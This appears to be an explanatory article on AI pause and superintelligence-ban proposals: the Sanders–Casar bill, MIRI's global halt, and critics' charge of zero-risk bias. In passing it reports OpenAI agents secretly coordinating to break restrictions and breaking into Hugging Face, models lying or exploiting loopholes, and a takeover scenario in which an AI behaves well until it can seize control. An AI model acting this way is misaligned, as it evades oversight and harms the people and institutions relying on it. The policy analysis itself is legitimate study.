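# Whether AI pauses and bans are valued as if they eliminated risk

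## The proposals and the suspected bias

An AI pause, or moratorium, is a temporary stop to developing artificial intelligence beyond some level. It can end on a set date, when a condition is met, or when someone decides to end it. A ban has no planned end and usually applies to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most people who argue for either one fear a catastrophe in which AI systems escape human control or help someone kill vast numbers of people. A pause would leave some of that danger in place, because some developers might cheat, others would not be covered, and work would eventually resume. The danger that remains after a measure takes effect is called its residual risk. If supporters value a pause as though its residual risk were zero, they may be overrating it.

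### From an open letter to a bill

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 scientists and industry figures signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. If the laboratories would not stop on their own, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading laboratory stopped. The signatories had considered from the start that some developers might carry on, since they wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include all the key developers.

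The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. This falls somewhere between a pause and a ban, since the prohibition has conditions for lifting it but no end date, and the conditions might never be met. Neither condition requires zero risk. Scientists who agree that something is safe enough to build are still judging how much danger to tolerate.

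*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes both documents in support of a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. The draft text, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt construction of new data centers until Congress enacts a law to protect the public from AI's dangers.

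Six months later, Sanders targeted the models themselves. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and released its text on September 23. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites a July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also cite promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and they present the bill as a way to make the companies keep those promises.

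The Act combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The later text seems narrower on performance. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats humans in most domains or tasks. The difference matters because the best current models arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks, so the earlier wording might outlaw products now on sale.

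The bill's scope is also uncertain. Casar told reporters that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" as well, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign, which would be a much weaker rule than a ban.

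The pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. In effect, it is a compute cap, a legal limit on the computing power used to train one model. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release.

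The condition for ending the pause, as reported, is administrative and does not require anyone to show that the danger has fallen. The pause would end with most of the risk intact if the department quickly wrote weak rules, and it could last for years if Congress refused to fund the department.

Companies that violate or try to circumvent these provisions would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, a term that usually means forced dissolution. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The international clause would make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. It would also supervise the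 destruction of any artificial superintelligence that someone had built.

### Prospects in Congress

Republicans controlled both chambers when the bill appeared, and an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), gave the bill "long odds". Democrats won the House and the Senate in the midterm elections on November 3. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, said that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top her party's agenda (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*).

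Her party's leaders have not put the ban there. ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026) describes healthcare as the early focus for the Congress that meets on January 3. The AI plans in a Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), concern electricity costs, independent testing of advanced systems and companies' liability for harm, but do not include the ban. The sponsors will also have to reintroduce their bill, since unfinished bills expire when the old Congress ends.

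President Trump is the larger obstacle. He has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and in the week of the bill's release he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" the technology. Overriding his veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Even if every member voted and every Democrat supported a ban, an override would need 11 more senators and 29 more representatives. Hashim does expect a strong law in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and thinks Trump might sign it. A general pause or a ban on superintelligence looks much less likely than such a law while Trump is in office.

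### Zero-risk bias and the ways a pause leaks

Zero-risk bias is a preference for eliminating one risk completely over a larger reduction in total risk. Suppose a household faces a yearly chance of fire of 1 in 1,000 from old wiring and 5 in 1,000 from a faulty boiler, and can afford only one repair. Rewiring would eliminate the first risk and leave a total of 5 in 1,000. Repairing the boiler would cut the second risk from 5 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 and leave a total of 3 in 1,000. A household that rewires anyway, so that it no longer has to worry about the wiring, shows the bias because it accepts a higher total risk in order to eliminate one source.

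A pause might attract this kind of thinking because a prohibition reduces the permitted amount of building to zero, whereas a testing rule openly leaves some chance of failure. Rhetoric can sharpen the contrast. Sanders has compared AI development to driving at a cliff, where a sensible driver brakes instead of just easing off the accelerator. In this analogy, stopping removes the danger entirely.

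A pause on AI may not stop progress in AI. Evasion is secret development by someone the pause binds. Displacement is open development by people or states the pause does not bind, including work that moves to them. Leakage covers both evasion and displacement. Overhang is potential that builds up during a pause, as unused computing power or better training methods, and that can cause a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends.

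So even at best, a pause rules out superintelligence only if the pause holds. Psychologists call it pseudocertainty when people treat an outcome as certain even though it is certain only if an earlier, uncertain step succeeds. It is a special case of the certainty effect, the habit of giving an outcome extra weight because it is certain rather than very likely. Pseudocertainty fits a pause better than the household example does, because replacing old wiring really does remove the danger from it.

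### Belief, premium and choice

People who discuss this suspicion can easily confuse three questions. Do supporters believe that a pause removes the risk? Do they value a reduction that brings the risk to zero more than an equally large reduction that leaves some risk? And is a pause the best choice anyway?

Belief is the easiest of these to investigate, because researchers can ask people what they think would happen. The premium is harder to measure because it concerns the weight people put on outcomes, so researchers have to offer them risk reductions of the same size, only some of which end at zero. Whether a pause is the best choice depends on leakage, overhang, costs and the alternatives, which can't be determined by studying what its supporters think.

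An example with invented numbers shows how the answers differ. Suppose the present course carries a 10 in 100 chance of catastrophe, with 6 of the 10 coming from developers a pause would bind and 4 from everyone else. The example leaves out evasion and overhang and treats the two risks as additive.

| Course | Developers the pause binds | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present course | 6 | 4 | 10 |
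| Pause, with much displacement | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Pause, with little displacement | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Testing rules plus an agreement with rivals | 3 | 2 | 5 |

A supporter who thinks a pause would bring the total to zero is wrong in both versions. But she may put no special weight on zero, and value a fall from 10 to 0 at exactly ten times a fall from 10 to 9. In that case her mistake is factual, and better information would correct it. If displacement turns out to be small, she has also chosen the best available option, though for a bad reason.

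A second supporter reads the table correctly, expects much displacement, and still prefers the pause because it makes the laboratories at home safe. He has no false beliefs, but he accepts a total risk of 6 when he could have 5 in order to see one column at zero, which is zero-risk bias. Yet if he turns out to be wrong about displacement and little work moves, the pause will have been the best option. A third supporter believes that displacement will be small, counts every point of risk alike, and chooses the pause because 4.5 is less than 5. All three sign the same letter, so an observer cannot tell them apart by their support for the pause.

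Paying more to eliminate a risk than to reduce it by the same amount is not always a mistake. Suppose a risk recurs each year for a century. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent. At half a percent it is about 39 percent, and at zero it is zero. The first half-point cut therefore lowers the risk over the century by 24 percentage points, and the second lowers it by 39. A person who pays more for the second cut is doing the arithmetic correctly. This argument applies to a measure that brings the risk to zero and keeps it there, which a temporary pause does not promise, but it does mean that a preference for zero risk is not enough to establish bias.

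Support for a pause is even weaker evidence of the bias. A signature or a yes in a poll shows which way someone leans, but not how much risk they expect to remain. Many people who back restrictions on AI also have other concerns. Tom's Hardware points out, for instance, that anger at data centers owes much to noise, pollution and electricity bills. Politicians can also sponsor bills they have little hope of passing. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) took the proposal as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for more aggressive AI policy, even if his own effort fails.

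Several supporters who explain their reasoning clearly allow for leakage. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that he would back a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, attached a similar condition to slowing down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt. The institute's researchers concede that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, might expose sensitive information during inspections and would impose costs on industry and markets. They favor it because they think that a race to superintelligence is more dangerous. Their comparison of the two risks may be mistaken, but it does not assume that the agreement would eliminate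 risk. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill in a personal capacity, likewise called a ban "a positive change", which claims only that it would improve the situation.

The bill is harder to interpret. Its language is absolute, but it includes penalties for people who circumvent it, a clause for countries it does not bind, and a procedure for destroying a superintelligence that exists despite it. Its drafters evidently considered that it might fail, but the clauses do not show whether they discounted its value enough for that risk.

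Better evidence of bias would be a supporter who agreed that another measure would leave less total risk over the same period, with no greater drawbacks, but still preferred the pause because it promised to eliminate one danger.

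## The case that a halt is the only robust option

The best-known advocates of stopping AI say no other measure would leave less risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, made the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They and MIRI want a halt, which MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes as a global moratorium on the most advanced AI until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk. Such a halt is a pause with a condition for ending it, which might take decades to meet. Andrea Miotti, founder of the nonprofit ControlAI, argues similarly for an international ban on superintelligence.

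### The argument

Put as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Present methods cannot make superintelligence safe.
2. A superintelligence made with those methods endangers everyone, whoever builds it and wherever they are.
3. Nobody can predict which training run will cross the line.
4. Governments can still find and stop the work, because it needs scarce chips and enormous data centers.
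5. So only a global halt can prevent catastrophe until someone solves alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

The pessimism about present methods starts from how developers make AI. MIRI's *The Problem* explains that they use an automated process to adjust a vast set of internal numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than writing the system line by line. Developers can check what the system does, but they can't give it a particular goal or confirm that it has that goal. MIRI compares this with evolution, which favored people who reproduced and left them with a taste for sugar, a good guide to nutrition until junk food arrived. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with no one able to switch the system off, so a superintelligence with the wrong goal could behave well until it had a real chance to take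 control, and humanity would not get a second try.

This claim covers only methods and understanding like today's, and MIRI expects that safer ways of building AI exist in principle. The evidence for the claim includes models that lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. Such failures show that present methods are unreliable, but they are much weaker evidence of how often those methods would fail catastrophically in a system nobody has built yet. A sympathetic *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong accepts the book's thesis with "probably" added before "dies".

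If whoever builds superintelligence cannot control it, it makes no difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it first. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, adds that even a technical solution to this problem would not be enough, since another company or country could rush ahead without using it. The halt therefore has to be global. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the United States might gain about six months by pausing alone, until the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US–China deal without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. On this reasoning, the domestic half of the Sanders–Casar bill would achieve little without the international half.

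The proposals are so broad because it is uncertain where AI development becomes dangerous. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that preventing superintelligence essentially means stopping all AI research and development. They answer yes to the objection *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, arguing that a limit set too low would hamper a few people with interesting projects, while one set too high would kill everyone. MIRI's draft agreement accordingly caps training at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause begins.

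Much of the argument that a halt could be enforced comes from Miotti. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The largest data centers draw as much power as small cities and are visible from space. But he warns that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

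### What "robust" means

Miotti calls prohibition "the only solution", and the book's *Resources for Chapter 13* calls a long global ban "the only real path forward". These claims are most defensible if they mean that a halt is the only robust option. An option is robust if its results are acceptable under many assumptions that nobody can rule out, including pessimistic ones. A robust option can still fail, and it need not be the best choice under the most likely assumption. The option with the highest expected value, by contrast, has the best average result when outcomes are weighted by their probability.

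In an invented example, alignment is either easy or hard. Careful development carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe if alignment is easy and a 60 percent risk if it is hard. A halt carries risks of 4 percent and 9 percent, because some developers might cheat and enforcement might start a war. For someone who sees only a 5 percent chance that alignment is hard, the average risk is just under 4 percent for careful development and just over 4 percent for the halt, so expected value narrowly favors development. But MIRI's researchers call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and only the halt stays below that limit in both cases. If cheating were common enough to raise the halt's risk in the hard case to 15 percent, neither option would stay below the limit in both cases. The halt would still be less risky than development if alignment is hard, but it would not be robust.

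*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* comes closest to testing a halt this way. In it, MIRI's governance team compares a halt with a US government race for dominance, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or a lasting authoritarian regime.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
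|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In the team's own judgment, the halt is no worse than any other course on each of the four risks, as one would want from a robust option. But the ratings seem to describe a world in which countries have already agreed to a halt and can enforce it. The team lists "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" separately, as drawbacks. It would be pseudocertainty to treat the low ratings as the risks of campaigning for a halt, since countries might never agree to one.

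A halt is robust to uncertainty about whether alignment is hard, but not to uncertainty about how people will build AI in the future. The draft agreement depends on tracking large numbers of chips, and its drafters concede that it would not be robust to a new approach that needed far less computing power.

Des Browne, a former UK Defence Secretary, goes further than calling a ban robust. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), published by the defense think tank RUSI, he calls prohibition "a sure-shot way" to keep humanity in control of AI. This may just be rhetorical exaggeration, since he also says that Britain cannot solve the problem alone. Still, one would expect such language from someone who values a ban as if it left no risk. MIRI's drafters avoid it, and name countries outside the agreement and secret projects by states inside it as ways their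 plan could fail.

### If one builder is enough

The claim that any builder endangers everyone is the advocates' best argument against half measures, but it also means that an incomplete halt can leave much of the risk in place. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 30 percent chance of building a fatal superintelligence within a decade. The chance that at least one does is 97 percent. Stopping five of them lowers it only to 83 percent, and stopping eight still leaves 51 percent. If each project risked only separate, limited damage, stopping eight of the ten would remove 80 percent of the expected harm.

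A halt therefore has to severely hinder the projects it fails to stop. If the two remaining projects had to work in secret with few chips, and each had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would fall to about 10 percent. An amount of evasion that would be a minor problem under most treaties could determine whether this one was worth having.

The nuclear precedent shows how demanding it is to require that nobody ever build a superintelligence. Miotti points out that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. Yet, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, India, Pakistan and Israel acquired such weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and so did North Korea, a former member. The world survived this because a state can own a bomb without using it. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, compare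 a single superintelligence built outside their treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, each of the four new nuclear states would have been a catastrophe, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be a terrible model.

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that governments would have much less reason to cheat. They argue that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders don't want to die, and that a government that understood superintelligence would see building it as suicide. Against governments that don't understand this, they would back the ban with military force if necessary. This is a fair reply about motives, but a willingness to bomb data centers in a country that disagrees about the danger is hard to reconcile with a "low" risk of war.

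### What an imperfect halt can buy

Advocates expect a halt to be imperfect. Yudkowsky and Soares write that research bans would not stop everyone, but would at least slow down people who had to work illegally, without funding or respectable colleagues. They say a monitoring regime could not last forever, since researchers would probably find more efficient methods eventually, or some rogue actor might subvert the ban. They want time, and think eighty years might well be enough. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement likewise describes the agreement's purpose as reducing the risk of extinction. The drafters think even a five-year pause might reduce that risk substantially, though it might also be too short.

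If nothing changes before a halt ends, the halt only postpones the catastrophe, though the delay would still be worth a great deal to everyone who lived in the meantime. Alignment research might succeed during the halt, although MIRI can imagine that taking several generations of researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares also hope that biotechnology could make people smarter, and so better able to solve the problem.

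A short delay can be worth having even if it doesn't change the final outcome. This reconciles two remarks by Yudkowsky that seem to conflict. In TIME in March 2023, he wrote that the six-month moratorium proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter would be better than none, but he refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. According to The Decoder, he later told The New York Times that if his book led to anything less than an effective shutdown treaty, the result would be a "sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

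But if delay counts in favor of an imperfect halt, it also counts in favor of anything else that causes delay, such as export controls or a slow approval process. A halt may well buy the most time, but its advocates can then no longer claim that it is the only thing that helps. They are also divided on whether to take smaller steps first. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against steps that merely keep a shutdown possible, whereas MIRI's governance team proposes to build up to its agreement in stages.

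The advocates' case is stronger against safety measures inside companies. MIRI points out that a company that discovers a danger and stops does nothing to restrain its competitors. The company can also change its mind. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether its models were too dangerous. Shortly before, OpenAI had said it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models.

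Government licensing partly escapes this objection because it binds every company in a country, and an international version could bind more. But advocates of a halt are pessimistic about present methods, and MIRI's drafters argue that regulators, who don't know how to align advanced AI either, would have no sound basis for approving it. The case for a halt over strict licensing therefore depends heavily on how likely present methods are to fail.

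### At 5 or 20 percent

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Few prominent experts go that high. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20 percent probability of catastrophe, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said 10 to 25 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, once suggested 10 percent over 20 years and later said he actually thought the risk was more than 50 percent.

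*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even a 10 percent risk should be enough to motivate a halt, because governments impose strict rules on industries such as nuclear power over dangers hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. This is a strong argument against continuing as now, but it does not establish that a halt is the only acceptable alternative. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent thinks that development will probably turn out fine, and a measure short of a halt might make it safer still.

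A second invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a halt has a 40 percent chance of failing, in which case development goes ahead at full risk, and that enforcing it adds 2 percentage points of risk from war. Strict licensing might halve the risk of building AI or cut it by only a tenth.

| Risk if building continues as now | With a halt | With licensing that halves the risk | With licensing that removes a tenth |
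|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 38% | 45% | 81% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 4% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

At 90 percent, the halt does better than either kind of licensing, even though it fails two times in five. At 5 percent, it does worse than effective licensing and only half a point better than weak licensing, without counting the medical and economic benefits it would delay. People can reach the table's 20 percent estimate in different ways, which can lead them to prefer different policies. One person thinks developers might make a fatal mistake that better practice could often prevent, so licensing might serve her as well as a halt, with fewer drawbacks. Another thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right about present methods. Licensing would do little in the case he fears, so he has good reason to want a halt even though he thinks they are probably wrong.

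Some people argue for a halt without relying on a high estimate of the risk. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, admits in *Stop!* (2026) that nobody knows for sure whether AI will take control. He wants clear evidence of safety before anyone builds AI that rapidly improves itself, which puts the burden of proof on the builders. This is reasonable given the stakes, but a halt has its own dangers, and its advocates need to show that those are smaller than the dangers of continuing.

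A low estimate of the risk also affects when to act. The forum post *AI pause can be the best course of action* argues that a pause can be the best option even if the baseline risk is 5 percent. One reply imagines that a big campaign fails to stop the release of a new model, the model does no great harm, and after this happens a few times, people ridicule the idea of pausing just when the world needs it. Miotti (2026), however, urges governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Waiting makes sense only if a clear warning will come while a halt is still possible, and the advocates doubt both that such a warning will come and that a halt would still be possible by then.

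Lower estimates of the danger would also make a halt less likely to hold. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a government might be reckless enough to build the AI if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They are confident that countries would comply because they expect leaders to come to share their view of the danger. If leaders settle on figures closer to Amodei's, more of them will be tempted to cheat, and a halt's chance of failure may be higher than 40 percent in the lower rows of the table.

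## The case that pauses are overvalued

Some people who think AI could cause a catastrophe still oppose a pause because they expect it to make things worse. Several of them took part in a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good they can. The main posts critical of a pause listed in the forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* were by Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, and Matthew Barnett, then at the research institute Epoch AI. Both reasoned from the behavior of GPT-4, which was six months old at the time.

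### Safety research without new models

Belrose argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so engineers work by trial and error, watching what the system does, correcting it and watching again. A pause at GPT-4's level would confine alignment researchers to models she thinks they could already align pretty well, so they would learn little about the more powerful systems that worry people.

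Her evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, which she treated as an accidental pause. Researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued on forums and ran toy experiments. She thought this had achieved very little and had spread some misleading ideas. Alignment research had made great progress since then, in her view, and she pointed to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had turned hard-to-control language models into usable assistants by training them on people's ratings of their answers. That training arguably made the models more capable too, so she doubted that alignment research could flourish if work on capabilities stopped.

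Readers of Belrose's essay disagreed about how much a pause would harm research. One commenter guessed that GPT-4 alone could support hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of experiments. Another, closer to her view, valued one year of current progress above ten years of research from before 2018. Belrose then clarified that she expected considerably worse research, not a return to pure theory.

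That is plausible, but it isn't enough to make a pause harmful, because even slow research adds something. Suppose researchers make one unit of progress a year with old models during a pause, and three units a year with the advanced models that come just before dangerous ones. Without a pause, the stage with advanced models lasts two years and yields six units. A five-year pause adds five units. If the advanced stage then lasts one year, the total is eight, and the pause has helped. If it lasts only three months, because computing power and better methods accumulated during the pause, the total is 5.75, and the pause has done slight harm. Belrose's argument therefore requires a sudden jump as well as slow research, and she did think almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps.

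Her argument is also relevant to when to pause. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary of the debate, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a "surgical pause" that would begin just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the best models to study. But nobody might recognize that moment when it came.

### What later models did to her argument

Belrose was optimistic partly because training can adjust every one of a model's internal numbers. She argued that a secret plan to harm people would not help the model earn good ratings, so training would tend to remove it. One commenter objected that GPT-4's good behavior was poor evidence about systems that could act on their own well enough to threaten people, because no system at the time could do so.

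Such systems now exist. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), researchers had sounded hopeful about alignment a few months earlier, but the break-in ended that optimism.

The break-in counts against Belrose's confidence but supports her point about feedback. Researchers could not have seen GPT-4 do anything like it, so a pause in 2023 would have prevented both the incident and whatever they learned from it. A pause today would hinder their research less than one in 2023, provided they could still use existing models, because those models already show some of the behavior that people feared. Researchers would still be unable to study problems that appear only in the next generation. They might also be unable to train large experimental models, because the Sanders–Casar threshold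 of 10^25 operations is about half of what GPT-4 took, according to an estimate in the comments under Belrose's essay.

Opposition to a pause no longer depends on thinking that alignment is going well. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* is by a writer who had supported a pause or slowdown and expected the recent incidents to lead to one. After talking with a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, the writer became more wary of pausing.

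### A pause that never ends

Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad. He argued against a long pause, and thought a brief one might become long. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research fairly quickly, but a 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to the 1963 treaty against testing above ground, which has no end date. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end.

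Requiring proof of safety makes this more likely. The AI that people fear most would hide its intentions even under close examination, so Barnett doubted that anyone could prove a system safe within decades, or perhaps even centuries. A longer pause might also lead to a larger jump in capability when it ended, which would give governments another reason to extend it.

A pause would get harder to enforce as computing got cheaper. Barnett estimated that 10^24 operations, the training cap in MIRI's draft agreement, cost about $1 million, and noted that the price of computing had halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if a ban on making chips raised their price elevenfold, about a decade of progress would cancel the increase. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. A pause would also delay cures for disease and aging, which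 would mostly harm people alive now.

Barnett allowed that the need for a police state could be a reason to think a long pause won't happen, or a reason to fear one. It can't fully be both, because if people refuse to accept the surveillance, the pause fails and they never suffer the full harm of maintaining it. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander called it "silly" to worry about world dictatorship, because global treaties usually fail by going unsigned or not working. But he took the risk of stagnation seriously, noting that California had nearly stopped building houses without becoming a police state. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, and thought a world without advanced AI had a better than even chance of ruin or steep decline within a century. Someone with those estimates can favor a short pause and still fear an endless one.

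Barnett was right that calls for restrictions would grow as AI improved. *AI moratorium*, an index of posts on the EA Forum, lists the Sanders–Casar bill and *We Must Pace The Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. These are only calls so far, so his forecast of long legal delays is untested. His view of the danger has held up less well. He thought the arguments for catastrophe were too abstract and detached from evidence about real systems, and he expected commercial incentives to produce AIs more ethical than most people. The break-in at Hugging Face provides some of the evidence he found missing, though it is far from showing that catastrophe is likely.

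His argument hardly applies to the Sanders–Casar pause, whose end does not depend on proof of safety. MIRI's halt is much closer to what he feared.

### The charge of bias

Belrose asked readers to distinguish the ideal pause that advocates want from the one governments would adopt. She predicted that a real pause would not cover major countries or chip research, would push work abroad or underground, and would end in a political fight unrelated to the state of safety research. If supporters compare their ideal pause with ordinary, flawed regulation, they will overvalue the pause.

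One contributor to *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a discussion thread named after an advocate of pausing, argued that people who wanted regulation thought about it in "far mode", as something remote that they could imagine working perfectly. Once regulation became a real possibility, the contributor said, they had to consider how governments behave. The contributor cited official bungling over a TikTok ban and COVID-19. These examples are reasons to expect a badly run pause, but they do not show that supporters had failed to expect one.

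Another critic on the Effective Altruism Forum blamed status quo bias, the habit of overvaluing what one already has, and a general aversion to uncertainty. The critic cited a 2023 Pew survey in which more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and psychological research that found people hopeful about their own lives but gloomy about society. The critic suggested that experts worry too because clever people are good at building arguments around an emotion.

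This evidence is weak. The survey measured only how worried people are about AI, not whether they overestimate what a pause would do about it. It is also unclear whether these biases lead people to favor or oppose a pause. Rapid AI development is the status quo in the industry, and a worldwide halt would have highly uncertain effects, so a person who disliked change and uncertainty might well oppose one.

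None of these critics tested supporters of a pause, for example by asking them to choose between a leaky pause and a rule that left less total risk. *Pause For Thought* quotes David Manheim, a policy researcher who argued for a moratorium, as concluding after the debate that the vast majority of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. People who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause, and he thought most pessimists were open to evidence that specific systems were safe. If he is right, many supporters who overvalue a pause have made a factual mistake rather than placing special value on certainty. This is only weak evidence against the critics' charge, because it is one participant's impression of an unusually analytical group.

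Critics of pauses don't need to allege bias. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges rejects the premise that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone and regards AI as roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are but perhaps more so. Someone who holds that view has no reason to think a ban is the only rational response.

### Which pause the critics are answering

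Manheim mainly replied that many opponents were attacking a proposal supporters had not made. He had written that nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce it, and that a country stopping alone would help the least responsible developers. He wanted governments to start monitoring large models and enforcing existing laws at once, while they negotiated an agreement among many countries. Existing models would stay in use and safety research would continue. Each country would also pass a law that, from 2025, blocked models larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed them.

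The Future of Life Institute's letter asked for a six-month pause, and tens of thousands of people signed it. Barnett thought it reasonable to take the signers at their word. But Alexander reports that the organizers could find nobody to defend a simple pause like that. He thought people had signed a compromise that few of them wanted, to show support for something close to it.

Manheim's reply shows that at least some supporters had thought about enforcement, though they may still have overrated it. The international regulator his plan required did not exist by the end of 2025, and he admitted that the debate had persuaded him a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued.

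Alexander later made a similar complaint in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue. A supporter proposes that the United States and China negotiate a pause that each can verify, and an opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead if America pauses alone. The supporter suggests better objections, such as that China might refuse or cheat, but the opponent ignores them. Alexander quotes the activist group PauseAI, which wants a treaty that China signs, and Yudkowsky, who writes that the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, a speaker at pause protests, describes a sequence that starts with company leaders, then moves to the United States and China, and then to everyone else.

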